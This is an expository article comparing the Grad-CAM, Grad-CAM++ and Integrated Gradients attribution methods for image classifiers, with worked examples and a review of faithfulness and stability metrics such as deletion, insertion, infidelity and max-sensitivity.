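# Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients compared on faithfulness and stability

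## How the three methods build their maps

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier. Each takes a trained neural network, a picture and a class such as "cat", and returns an attribution map, an array of numbers showing how much each part of the picture contributed to the network's output for that class. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the picture.

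A map is faithful if it reflects what the network used, and stable if it changes little when the picture changes slightly. The comparison covers which of the three methods does best on each property, and whether improving one worsens the other. For real photographs, there is no known correct map to check against. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to detect tumours from X-rays in which every positive image happens to have a small cross at the bottom. The network will learn to find the cross, so a map that highlights it is faithful, although a doctor would call it wrong.

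### Classifiers, scores and gradients

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. Birchfield (2026) explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that each number in a greyscale image is the brightness of one pixel, typically from 0 for black to 255 for white; a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 224×224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, therefore holds 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function that turns these numbers into one raw score per class, called a logit. A final step called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

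Most networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. In deeper layers, the grids are smaller and the patterns are more abstract, going from edges to object parts. Many layers then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

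A gradient measures how fast the class score changes when one number in the network changes slightly and its neighbours stay fixed. If the gradient at some activation is 3, raising that activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Computing gradients takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network (backpropagation) gives them for every number at once. However, they describe only small changes. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) distinguish local sensitivity from causal contribution. A feature can contribute a lot to the score even when changing it slightly no longer affects the score.

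### Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) take gradients at the last convolutional layer. They consider this layer the best available compromise because its filters respond to class-level content, such as object parts, and its feature maps keep the spatial information that the later fully connected layers lose.

Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map of that layer, $A^k_{ij}$ for its activation at row $i$ and column $j$, and $y^c$ for the logit of class $c$. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every activation, then averages the gradients over the $Z$ positions of each feature map. The average is that map's weight:

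$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps in proportion to their weights and applies a ReLU to the sum:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU to keep only the regions that raise the score of the chosen class. Negative regions probably belong to other classes in the picture, and the maps located objects less well without the ReLU.

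At this stage $L$ is only as large as a feature map, which is 14×14 for VGG, an older network with several fully connected layers at the end, and 7×7 for ResNet-50. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025) uses ResNet-50 and enlarges the 7×7 grid to 224×224 by bilinear interpolation, the usual method, which makes each new pixel a blend of the nearest grid values. The result is a smooth blob because all 50,176 pixels are interpolated from 49 numbers, roughly one per 32×32 block. Software usually also rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, so a constant factor in the weights doesn't change the picture.

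Averaging the gradients loses more information in some networks than in others. ResNet-50 averages each of its last feature maps to a single number and feeds those numbers to one linear layer. The gradient is therefore the same at every position of a feature map, and averaging it loses nothing. Before the ReLU, the values in the weighted sum of the maps add up to the logit minus the linear layer's bias. On networks of this kind, Grad-CAM reproduces an older method called class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on them.

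In VGG the gradient varies from position to position, and Grad-CAM discards this variation by averaging. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) criticizes this step. Because $w_k$ is a single number, each term $w_k A^k$ either keeps the feature map's pattern or flips its sign everywhere, so one feature map cannot count for the class at one position and against it at another.

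Two feature maps of 2×2 cells are enough to show the problem. Let the activations be

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and let the gradients of the class score be

$$G^1=\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}+1&+1\\+1&+1\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradients of the first map average to zero, so $w_1=0$ and the map contributes nothing. The second map has $w_2=1$, so Grad-CAM returns 1 in the top right cell and 0 everywhere else. But the gradient is positive at both active cells of the first map. HiResCAM, which multiplies activation by gradient cell by cell, gives those cells 0.5 each and the top right cell 1. Grad-CAM misses half of the evidence for the class because, when it averages the first map's gradients, those at the two inactive cells cancel those at the two active ones.

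### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) proposed Grad-CAM++ because Grad-CAM did poorly on images with several objects of the same class and often covered only part of a single object. They illustrate the cause with three feature maps on a grid of 80 cells, in which 15, 4 and 2 cells are active and each active cell has a gradient of 1. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole grid, which gives weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so a feature that activates only two cells almost disappears from the final map.

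Their remedy is to replace the plain average with a sum in which every position has its own coefficient, and to admit only positive gradients:

$$w_k=\sum_{i,j}\alpha^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij}),\qquad \alpha^k_{ij}=\frac{(g^k_{ij})^2}{2(g^k_{ij})^2+S_k\,(g^k_{ij})^3}$$

Here $g^k_{ij}$ is the gradient of the logit at one position and $S_k$ is the sum of all activations in feature map $k$. Where the gradient is zero, the coefficient is also zero. The squares and cubes come from second and third derivatives, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the exponential of the logit as their class score, and in a network made of linear layers and ReLUs the higher derivatives of an exponential reduce to powers of the first. Grad-CAM++ adds a ReLU inside the weights to count features that push the score up and ignore those that hold it down. As in Grad-CAM, it then takes a weighted sum of the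 feature maps, applies a final ReLU and enlarges the result.

In the 80-cell illustration, the formula gives coefficients of 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4, and weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5. As intended, these weights are far more even than a ratio of 15 to 4 to 2.

In the 2×2 example both feature maps have activations that sum to 1, so every positive gradient of 1 gets a coefficient of 1/(2+1), or 1/3. The first map has two such gradients and a weight of 2/3; the second has four and a weight of 4/3. Rescaled so that the largest value is 1, the Grad-CAM++ map is

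$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM++ restores the diagonal that Grad-CAM cancelled, but the same rule can also credit cells that count against the class. If the two active cells of $A^1$ were at the top right and bottom left, where its gradients are −1, and nothing else changed, the weight would still be 2/3, because it depends on the positive gradients and the sum of the activations. That weight applies to the whole feature map. Grad-CAM would leave the bottom left cell blank, while Grad-CAM++ would mark it as evidence for the class, at a fifth of the maximum, even though raising the activation there would lower the score.

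### Grad-CAM with positive gradients only

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, argue that the elaborate coefficients hardly matter in practice. Their argument is easy to check on the formula. Divide the top and bottom by the squared gradient and the coefficient becomes

$$\alpha^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{2+S_k\,g^k_{ij}}$$

If $S_k g^k_{ij}$ is small compared with 2, every coefficient is close to 1/2, so the weight is about half the sum of the positive gradients. Grad-CAM with its negative gradients set to zero has nearly the same weights up to a constant factor, which the rescaling removes.

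For one picture passed through VGG16, Lerma and Lucas found that the product mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.15. By the formula, this puts the coefficients between about 0.47 and 0.56, though they report 0.48 to 0.53. Across 10,000 pictures from ImageNetV2, a test set of everyday photographs, the coefficients again clustered around 1/2.

This weakens the original motivation for Grad-CAM++. The weights in the 80-cell illustration even out only because the product there is large, at 15, 4 and 2. When all the coefficients are near 1/2, the weights return to the proportions 15 to 4 to 2, as in Grad-CAM. The remaining difference is that Grad-CAM++ removes negative gradients.

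In the 2×2 example, positive-gradient Grad-CAM has weights of 0.5 and 1, and after rescaling its map is identical to the Grad-CAM++ map above. The methods agree exactly here because the two feature maps have equal sums. If the value of the active cell in $A^2$ is doubled, the diagonal is 0.17 under Grad-CAM++ and 0.125 under positive-gradient Grad-CAM.

Lerma and Lucas also masked each picture by multiplying it by its map, fed the result back to the network and took the ratio of the class probabilities under two methods. They used 4,219 pictures that the network had classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. The ratio of Grad-CAM++ to Grad-CAM averaged 1.24 when the maps came from gradients of the logit and 1.27 when they came from gradients of the probability. The ratio of positive-gradient Grad-CAM to Grad-CAM averaged 1.16 and 1.25 respectively, and the ratio of Grad-CAM++ to positive-gradient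 Grad-CAM averaged 1.06 and 1.01. So most of the difference between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM does come from dropping the negative gradients.

"Equivalent" is a little strong for the logit version, though. Judging by the spread of those ratios, the two methods typically differed by a factor of up to about 1.5 on a single picture, compared with 1.1 for probability gradients. The test also covers only one dataset, and Lerma and Lucas leave other networks to future work.

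In ResNet-50, the gradient is uniform within each of the last feature maps, so it cannot cancel within a map as in the 2×2 case. Positive-gradient Grad-CAM discards every feature map with a negative weight, whereas Grad-CAM subtracts those maps' contributions from the total. Without this subtraction, the heatmap tends to be broader.

They also object to the derivation and the arithmetic. Chattopadhyay and colleagues solve for the coefficients with far more unknowns than equations, so there are infinitely many solutions, and the derivation treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations. The formula is therefore a rule of thumb, though it may still work. Its denominator can also come close to zero, producing very large coefficients. The most extreme on ImageNetV2 were about −1,400,000 and 559,000.

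A near-zero denominator should rarely affect the map. Activations that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so the coefficient never exceeds 1/2 where the gradient is positive. The denominator can approach zero only where the gradient is negative, and there the ReLU inside the weight multiplies the coefficient by zero. Problems can still arise in layers whose activations can be negative, or in the rare case that the denominator is exactly zero, which would happen in the 2×2 example if the first map's activations summed to 2.

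### Integrated Gradients

Both CAM methods take their gradients at the picture itself, and a gradient there can be zero for a feature that matters. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show this with a tiny network of two inputs that computes

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$$

At the point (1, 1), the inputs sum to 2 but the output stays at 1, a flattening called saturation. A small change to either input doesn't affect the output, so both gradients are zero. Setting one input to 0 also leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 brings it down to 0, so the two inputs together account for all of the output.

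It is common in real networks too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes an experiment on Inception, an image classifier from Google, in which researchers brightened pictures step by step from black to their normal brightness. For most pictures, the score had levelled off by about a fifth of normal brightness, and both the logits and the probabilities flattened.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, respond by collecting gradients along the whole way up. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of anything to recognise, usually a black image. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the picture $x$, averages the gradient at each input number over that path, and multiplies the average by how far the number has moved:

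$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

$F$ is the class score, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. With a black baseline, the path is a series of copies of the picture that go from black to full brightness. Integrated Gradients gives one value for each pixel in each colour channel, and the three channels are usually summed for display.

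For the saturating function with baseline (0, 0), the path consists of the points $(t,t)$, where the inputs sum to $2t$. Both gradients are 1 until $t$ reaches 1/2, when the output stops rising, and 0 after that. The average gradient is 1/2, and since each input has moved by 1, each receives an attribution of 0.5.

Those two halves add up to 1, which is the output at (1, 1) minus the output at (0, 0). This is no accident. Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness:

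$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

The proof uses the chain rule. As $t$ grows, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs, of each input's gradient times its difference from its baseline value. Integrating that rate from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ shows that the attributions sum to the total change in the score. If the baseline scores near zero, as a black image does for most classes, the attributions sum to approximately the class score itself.

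Completeness does not determine how credit is divided among the inputs, because any path from the baseline to the picture gives attributions with the same sum. In the example, a path that raises $x_1$ to 1 first and $x_2$ afterwards gives all the credit to $x_1$, because the output has already saturated when $x_2$ begins to change. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, since it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs that play the same role and have equal values. That is a good reason to prefer it, but a map can satisfy completeness and still distribute the credit in a way that misrepresents the network.

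A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%. They advise checking that the attributions sum to the change in score and adding steps if they don't. With a single step, the formula uses only the gradient at the picture itself, and in the saturating example it returns zero for both inputs. With 20 steps, each input gets 0.45 or 0.5, depending on which gradient the software reports at the corner where the function becomes flat.

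A single point where the gradient is undefined does not affect the exact integral. However, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that in networks with ReLUs or maximum operations, the gradient may be undefined along the whole path. For example, $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has no gradient where $x_1 = x_2$, which is true at every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

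The choice of baseline changes the map. With the same saturating function and the same input (1, 1), but a baseline of (0, 0.5), the output saturates a third of the way along the path, so $x_1$ receives 1/3 and $x_2$ receives 1/6. An input value that equals its baseline always receives zero, however important it is, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. With a black baseline, the black pupil of an eye therefore cannot receive any attribution.

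*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual alternatives, including a blurred copy of the picture, the mean of the dataset and an average over many training images. Each reflects a different idea of what it means for a feature to be missing, and no theorem establishes which is right.

Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021) applied the path idea to the CAM family in *Integrated Grad-CAM*. They argue that Grad-CAM violates a requirement that Integrated Gradients meets, namely that an input must get a non-zero attribution if changing it alone changes the output. Their hybrid in effect averages Grad-CAM-style maps over the brightened copies, which gives it a protection against saturation that plain Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ lack.

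### Where the maps differ

| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients taken at | a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one | the same | the input, at many points on a path |
| Detail | one value per grid cell (7×7 in ResNet-50) | the same | one value per pixel and colour channel |
| Sign | zero or positive | zero or positive | positive or negative |
| Negative gradients | can cancel positive ones | dropped from the weights | counted |
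| Baseline | none | none | required |
| Adds up to the change in score | not in general | no | yes, up to the error of the sum |

In practice, the methods differ most in how detailed their maps are. An enlarged 7×7 map from Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++ gives neighbouring pixels almost the same rank, so a test that removes the top-ranked pixels cuts out whole patches. With an Integrated Gradients map, the same test may remove scattered dots. The two kinds of map also respond differently to small changes in the picture.

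Choosing an earlier layer gives the CAM methods more detailed maps, but Domeniconi and colleagues, who give 56×56 as a typical size for shallow layers, describe the maps from them as noisier and less specific to the class. Selvaraju and colleagues likewise found that Grad-CAM lost its ability to tell classes apart as they moved towards the shallow layers of a ResNet. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, have no last convolutional layer, so *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a normalisation layer in the final block and rearranges its activations into a grid. Fully specifying a Grad-CAM map therefore requires naming the layer, much as specifying an Integrated Gradients map requires naming the baseline.

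The sign of an attribution can change a pixel's rank. In an eye scan that Sundararajan and colleagues examined for diabetic eye disease, the rims of the lesions received positive attributions and their interiors negative ones. The interiors therefore rank at the bottom by signed value but near the top by absolute value.

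## How faithfulness and stability are scored

Real photographs have no known correct map, so when a map highlights an odd region, it is hard to tell whether the method went wrong or the network really relies on that region. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would separate these two cases from each other, or from the side effects of altering the picture, so they argued from axioms.

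Human judgement can't substitute for a known correct map. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the box that an annotator drew around the object. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) points out that if a network recognises a car partly by the road, a faithful map may count as a miss. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) describes an attempt to obtain known correct maps by generating images from rules, as in tests of human visual reasoning. This approach worked only with very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones.

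Researchers therefore use indirect scores. To score faithfulness, they alter the picture and check whether the network's output changes as the map implies. To score stability, they alter the picture very slightly and measure how much the map changes.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two widely used faithfulness scores, and their supplementary material for *RISE* gives the algorithms. The deletion score takes four steps:

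1. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the next few pixels in the ranking with a constant value and record the class probability.
3. Repeat step 2 until no original pixels remain.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

The insertion score runs the other way. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels, again from the highest-ranked down. Let $p_0$ be the class probability at the start and $p_i$ the probability after $i$ of $n$ steps. By the trapezoid rule, which joins the points of the curve with straight lines, the area in both cases is

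$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{i-1}+p_i}{2}$$

The deletion and insertion scores both lie between 0 and 1. A low deletion score is good because removing the pixels that matter should make the probability fall quickly, and a high insertion score is good because restoring them should make it rise quickly.

The scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels, and Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different replacement for each test. They used blur for insertion because it avoids the sharp edges that appear when a region is restored on a plain canvas, where an oval region might look like a balloon to the classifier. Blur doesn't suit deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

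To see how the two scores differ, take an image of four equal patches, A to D. The class probability is 0.9 if A or B is present and 0.1 if both are missing. C and D make no difference. Three maps might rank the patches as follows:

| Order | Probability during deletion | Deletion score | Probability during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 |
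| A, C, B, D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 |
| A, C, D, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the averages over the four deletion steps are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 1.6/4, or 0.40. All three maps get the best possible insertion score, because the probability reaches 0.9 as soon as A is back, but the last map gets the worst possible deletion score. A map needs to identify only one sufficient patch to score well on insertion, whereas deletion requires it to identify every redundant one.

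A photograph of two dogs is a natural example of A and B. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed Grad-CAM++ partly for such pictures. Of these two scores, only deletion improves when a method also finds the second dog.

A map's level of detail also affects its scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion tends to favour sharp maps and insertion spread-out ones. The researchers tested this by varying the grid size of their own method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They prefer deletion because it starts near the original picture, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. That advantage fades as the test goes on, since a full deletion run ends with a blank image.

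Some studies stop before changing all the pixels. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions cut-offs at 3.6%, 30% and 50% of the pixels. If the four-patch test stopped after one patch, all three maps would have the same deletion score.

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so doubling every value in a map does not change either score. With Integrated Gradients, the tester has to decide whether to rank pixels by signed or absolute value. The scores also depend on the network's initial confidence, so a picture with a starting probability of 0.3 will usually have a low deletion score under any map. Comparisons between methods therefore need the same pictures and network.

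### Average drop in confidence

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a quicker test. Like Lerma and Lucas, they mask the picture by multiplying it by its map, and feed the result to the network once. If $Y_i$ is the network's confidence in the class for the full picture $i$ and $O_i$ its confidence for the masked one, the average drop over $N$ pictures is

$$\text{average drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}$$

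A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%, and a rise counts as zero. A smaller drop is better. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also report the percentage of pictures on which confidence rises and the percentage on which Grad-CAM++ has a smaller drop than Grad-CAM.

Unlike deletion and insertion, the average drop depends on the magnitudes in the map. It favours broad maps, since a map that equals 1 everywhere leaves the picture unchanged and gets a perfect score. In the four-patch image, a map that keeps only A also has a drop of zero, so, as with insertion, finding B does not improve the score.

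### Infidelity

A map can also serve as a forecast. If the attributions are right, adding them up over the altered pixels should give the change in the output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turn this into a score by taking the mean squared error of the forecast:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

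Here $f$ is the class score, $\Phi(x)$ is the map for picture $x$, and $I$ is a random change subtracted from the picture. $I^{\top}\Phi(x)$ is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times its attribution. $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over many such changes.

The product makes sense only if an attribution is a rate, like a gradient, that gives the change in score per unit of change in the pixel. Integrated Gradients has already multiplied each pixel's rate by that pixel's difference from the baseline, so for maps like these, $I$ in the product must be a list of ones and zeros marking the pixels that the tester returns to the baseline. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds of map separately.

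Infidelity rewards a map for accurately predicting how much the network's score drops when patches are removed. In the four-patch image, if the baseline is blank and the network treats A and B alike, Integrated Gradients gives A and B 0.4 each and C and D nothing, because the attributions must add up to 0.8, the difference between the image's score of 0.9 and the baseline's 0.1. Suppose the tester removes A alone, B alone or both, equally often. The map predicts drops of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, while the actual drops are 0, 0 and 0.8, so the infidelity is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0)/3, or 0.107.

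No map can have zero infidelity in this test, because a sum of separate attributions can't represent "either A or B". The best map assigns 0.267 each to A and B and has an infidelity of 0.071, but its values don't add up to the total change.

The choice of $I$ affects which map scores best. If the tester always removes all four patches, the Integrated Gradients map has an infidelity of zero, the best possible score. More generally, Yeh and colleagues prove that when $I$ is always the full difference from the baseline, minimising infidelity is equivalent to satisfying completeness. If the tester removes only single patches, a map of zeros has the best possible score.

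Yeh and colleagues remove random squares from photographs rather than scattered pixels, because a missing pixel's neighbours still hold most of its information. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* uses random noise instead, so two papers can report "infidelity" scores for the same method that come from different tests.

Infidelity depends heavily on a map's scale. Kowsar and colleagues stretch every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it, which makes the methods look comparable but removes the units needed to forecast the change in score. In the first version of the four-patch test, stretching the values of 0.4 to 1 raises the infidelity from 0.107 to 1.147, even though the ranking of the patches does not change. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ values are also never negative, so they cannot predict that removing a patch will raise the score.

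Yeh and colleagues tested infidelity on networks when they roughly knew which part of the image each one relied on. They made images with a photograph of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one network that relied on the photograph and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen people looked at the maps and guessed which half the network had used. They were right 88% of the time with the map that minimises infidelity, 53% with Integrated Gradients (infidelity 0.35) and 47% with plain gradients (infidelity 0.55).

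This is weaker support than it seems, because the winning map came from blanking out exactly the left or right half, which matched the question participants had to answer. The other maps all performed at about chance level.

### Max-sensitivity and local Lipschitz estimates

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use a medical example to explain why stability matters. A map highlights one part of a tissue image as the sign of a tumour. A second image looks identical and gets the same diagnosis, but its map highlights a different part. A doctor would have little reason to trust either map.

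Yeh and colleagues measure this with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map $\Phi$ within a distance $r$ of the picture $x$:

$$\text{max-sensitivity}=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\;\|\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\|$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide by the size of the change in the picture. The result is an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the map can change near $x$:

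$$\hat L(x)=\max_{0<\|y-x\|\le \epsilon}\;\frac{\|\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\|}{\|y-x\|}$$

A lower max-sensitivity or Lipschitz estimate means a more stable map. Suppose changing the picture by 0.1 moves the map by 0.3, and changing it by 0.01 moves the map by 0.2. Max-sensitivity is then the larger movement, 0.3, and the Lipschitz estimate is the larger ratio of map movement to picture change, 0.2/0.01 = 20.

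A drawback of the ratio is that it can have no upper limit in networks with ReLUs, because the gradient can jump at a corner of the function. Two pictures on either side of the corner can be arbitrarily close and still have different gradient maps. Max-sensitivity, by contrast, stays finite as long as the map's values do.

Nobody can check every picture within the radius, and studies differ in how thoroughly they search. Yeh and colleagues draw random samples, which can underestimate the true maximum but not overestimate it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use an optimiser limited to 200 evaluations, or 40 for slow methods, and found that even this took too much computation to repeat over many full-size photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues run an attack of up to 300 steps, each in the direction that most disrupts the map, while limiting the change to every pixel and keeping the predicted class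 the same. A method that looks stable under random noise can still fail under such an attack.

Both formulas compare magnitudes, so multiplying a map by ten makes it look ten times less stable. Comparing Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients therefore requires putting their maps on a common scale first.

A map that is the same for every picture has perfect stability, so a low value isn't always better. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that there is no ideal value and use their estimate only to compare methods. If the network reacts to background noise, they think a map for debugging should probably show that noise. A map meant to teach people about the subject of the pictures should leave it out, and may need to be more stable than the network.

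### Rank correlation, SSIM and top-k overlap

Other studies use a similarity measure to compare the maps before and after a change, with higher similarity meaning greater stability. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS; Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026), a stability benchmark, uses three such measures.

Rank correlation is Spearman's measure. It replaces every value with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, $r$ and $s$:

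$$\rho=\frac{\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)(s_j-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2\,\sum_j (s_j-\bar s)^2}}$$

Top-k overlap looks only at the $k$ highest values in each map. It divides the number of positions that both sets share by the number that appear in at least one:

$$J_k=\frac{|\text{top}_k(\Phi_1)\cap \text{top}_k(\Phi_2)|}{|\text{top}_k(\Phi_1)\cup \text{top}_k(\Phi_2)|}$$

Ghorbani and colleagues instead count the shared positions without dividing by the union. Two maps that share 50 of their top 100 pixels agree on 50% by that count but have a top-k overlap of 0.33.

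Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps by their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$, with two small constants that prevent division by zero:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_1\mu_2+c_1}{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{12}+c_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+c_2}$$

Rank correlation and top-k overlap compare order, and SSIM compares magnitudes. For example, let a map give patches A to D the values 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. After a small change to the picture, the map might flatten to 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, or A and B might swap values. The measures treat these two outcomes very differently (SSIM here uses FASS's constants and one window for all four values):

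| Measure | Flattened map | A and B swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw values | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Distance after rescaling to 0–1 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| SSIM after rescaling to 0–1 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.8 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 |

The two changes are about equally large in raw distance. Rescaling hides most of the flattening, and rank-based measures are unaffected by it.

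Rank correlation can also make maps look more alike than they are. *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) shows that two random lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries is set to zero. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives zero to every black pixel, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU can set large areas to zero. The paper's remedy is to compare only the pixels that differ from the baseline.

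Taking absolute values first can have a similar effect. Yeh and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients maps from a ResNet-50 before and after randomising its last layer. The rank correlation was 0.18 with signed values and 0.61 with absolute ones.

Top-k overlap counts only exact pixel matches, so a near miss scores no better than a distant one. If the scattered dots of an Integrated Gradients map all move by one pixel, the overlap may fall to zero, while a broad Grad-CAM blob shifted equally far will still mostly cover its old position. SSIM compares windows of pixels instead, but *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) uses it only as a reference, citing evidence that it poorly predicts how similar two images look to people.

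FASS averages the three measures into one score, with $k$ set to 100. Before averaging, it converts rank correlation to a 0–1 scale by adding 1 and halving, so two unrelated maps get 0.5 on that measure. It scores only pairs of pictures that the network gives the same top class, since a map should change if the prediction does. Max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate don't filter pairs this way. Even in pairs that pass the filter, the probability of the top class may differ a good deal.

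### Two meanings of "sensitivity"

In the work of Yeh and colleagues, and of Kowsar and colleagues, who shorten max-sensitivity to "Sensitivity", the word refers to instability, and a low value is good. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same word for two axioms that a method should satisfy:

- Sensitivity(a): if the picture and the baseline differ in one input only, and the network's outputs for them differ, that input must get a non-zero attribution.
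- Sensitivity(b): if the output does not depend on an input at all, that input must get zero.

Plain gradients can violate Sensitivity(a) because they are zero where the output has saturated. Integrated Gradients satisfies it through completeness, which means that if only one input differs from the baseline, that input must receive the whole change in output. It also satisfies Sensitivity(b).

Neither axiom limits how much a map may change between two similar pictures. Integrated Gradients can therefore satisfy the sensitivity axiom and still have a high sensitivity score, which counts against it because it means the map changes a lot when the picture changes slightly.

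### Changing the network instead of the picture

All these scores measure stability under small changes to the picture, with the network held fixed. Some studies apply the same similarity measures to changes in the network instead. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses rank correlation and SSIM to compare maps before and after randomising the network's weights. High similarity is a bad sign in this test, because it suggests that the map depends little on what the network learned.

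A network retrained from different random weights may reach the same accuracy as the original but rely on different parts of a picture, in which case faithful maps of the two networks should differ. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical maps only when two networks give the same output for every possible input. Integrated Gradients meets that requirement because it uses only the gradients of the output with respect to the input. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ may not, because they also depend on the feature maps inside the network.

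## What theory proves about a trade-off

Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about averaging a map over nearby pictures, and both can be right because they measure faithfulness differently. Yeh and colleagues prove that averaging can make a map both more stable and more faithful. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the same averaging can make a map less faithful.

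### The most stable map and the most faithful map

A constant map, the same for every picture, minimises max-sensitivity but contains no information about the picture or the network. A stability score is therefore of little use without a faithfulness score. Yeh and colleagues add that some sensitivity may be legitimate. If the network reacts strongly to small changes in the picture, forcing its maps to stay nearly the same can make them less faithful and bring them closer to a constant map.

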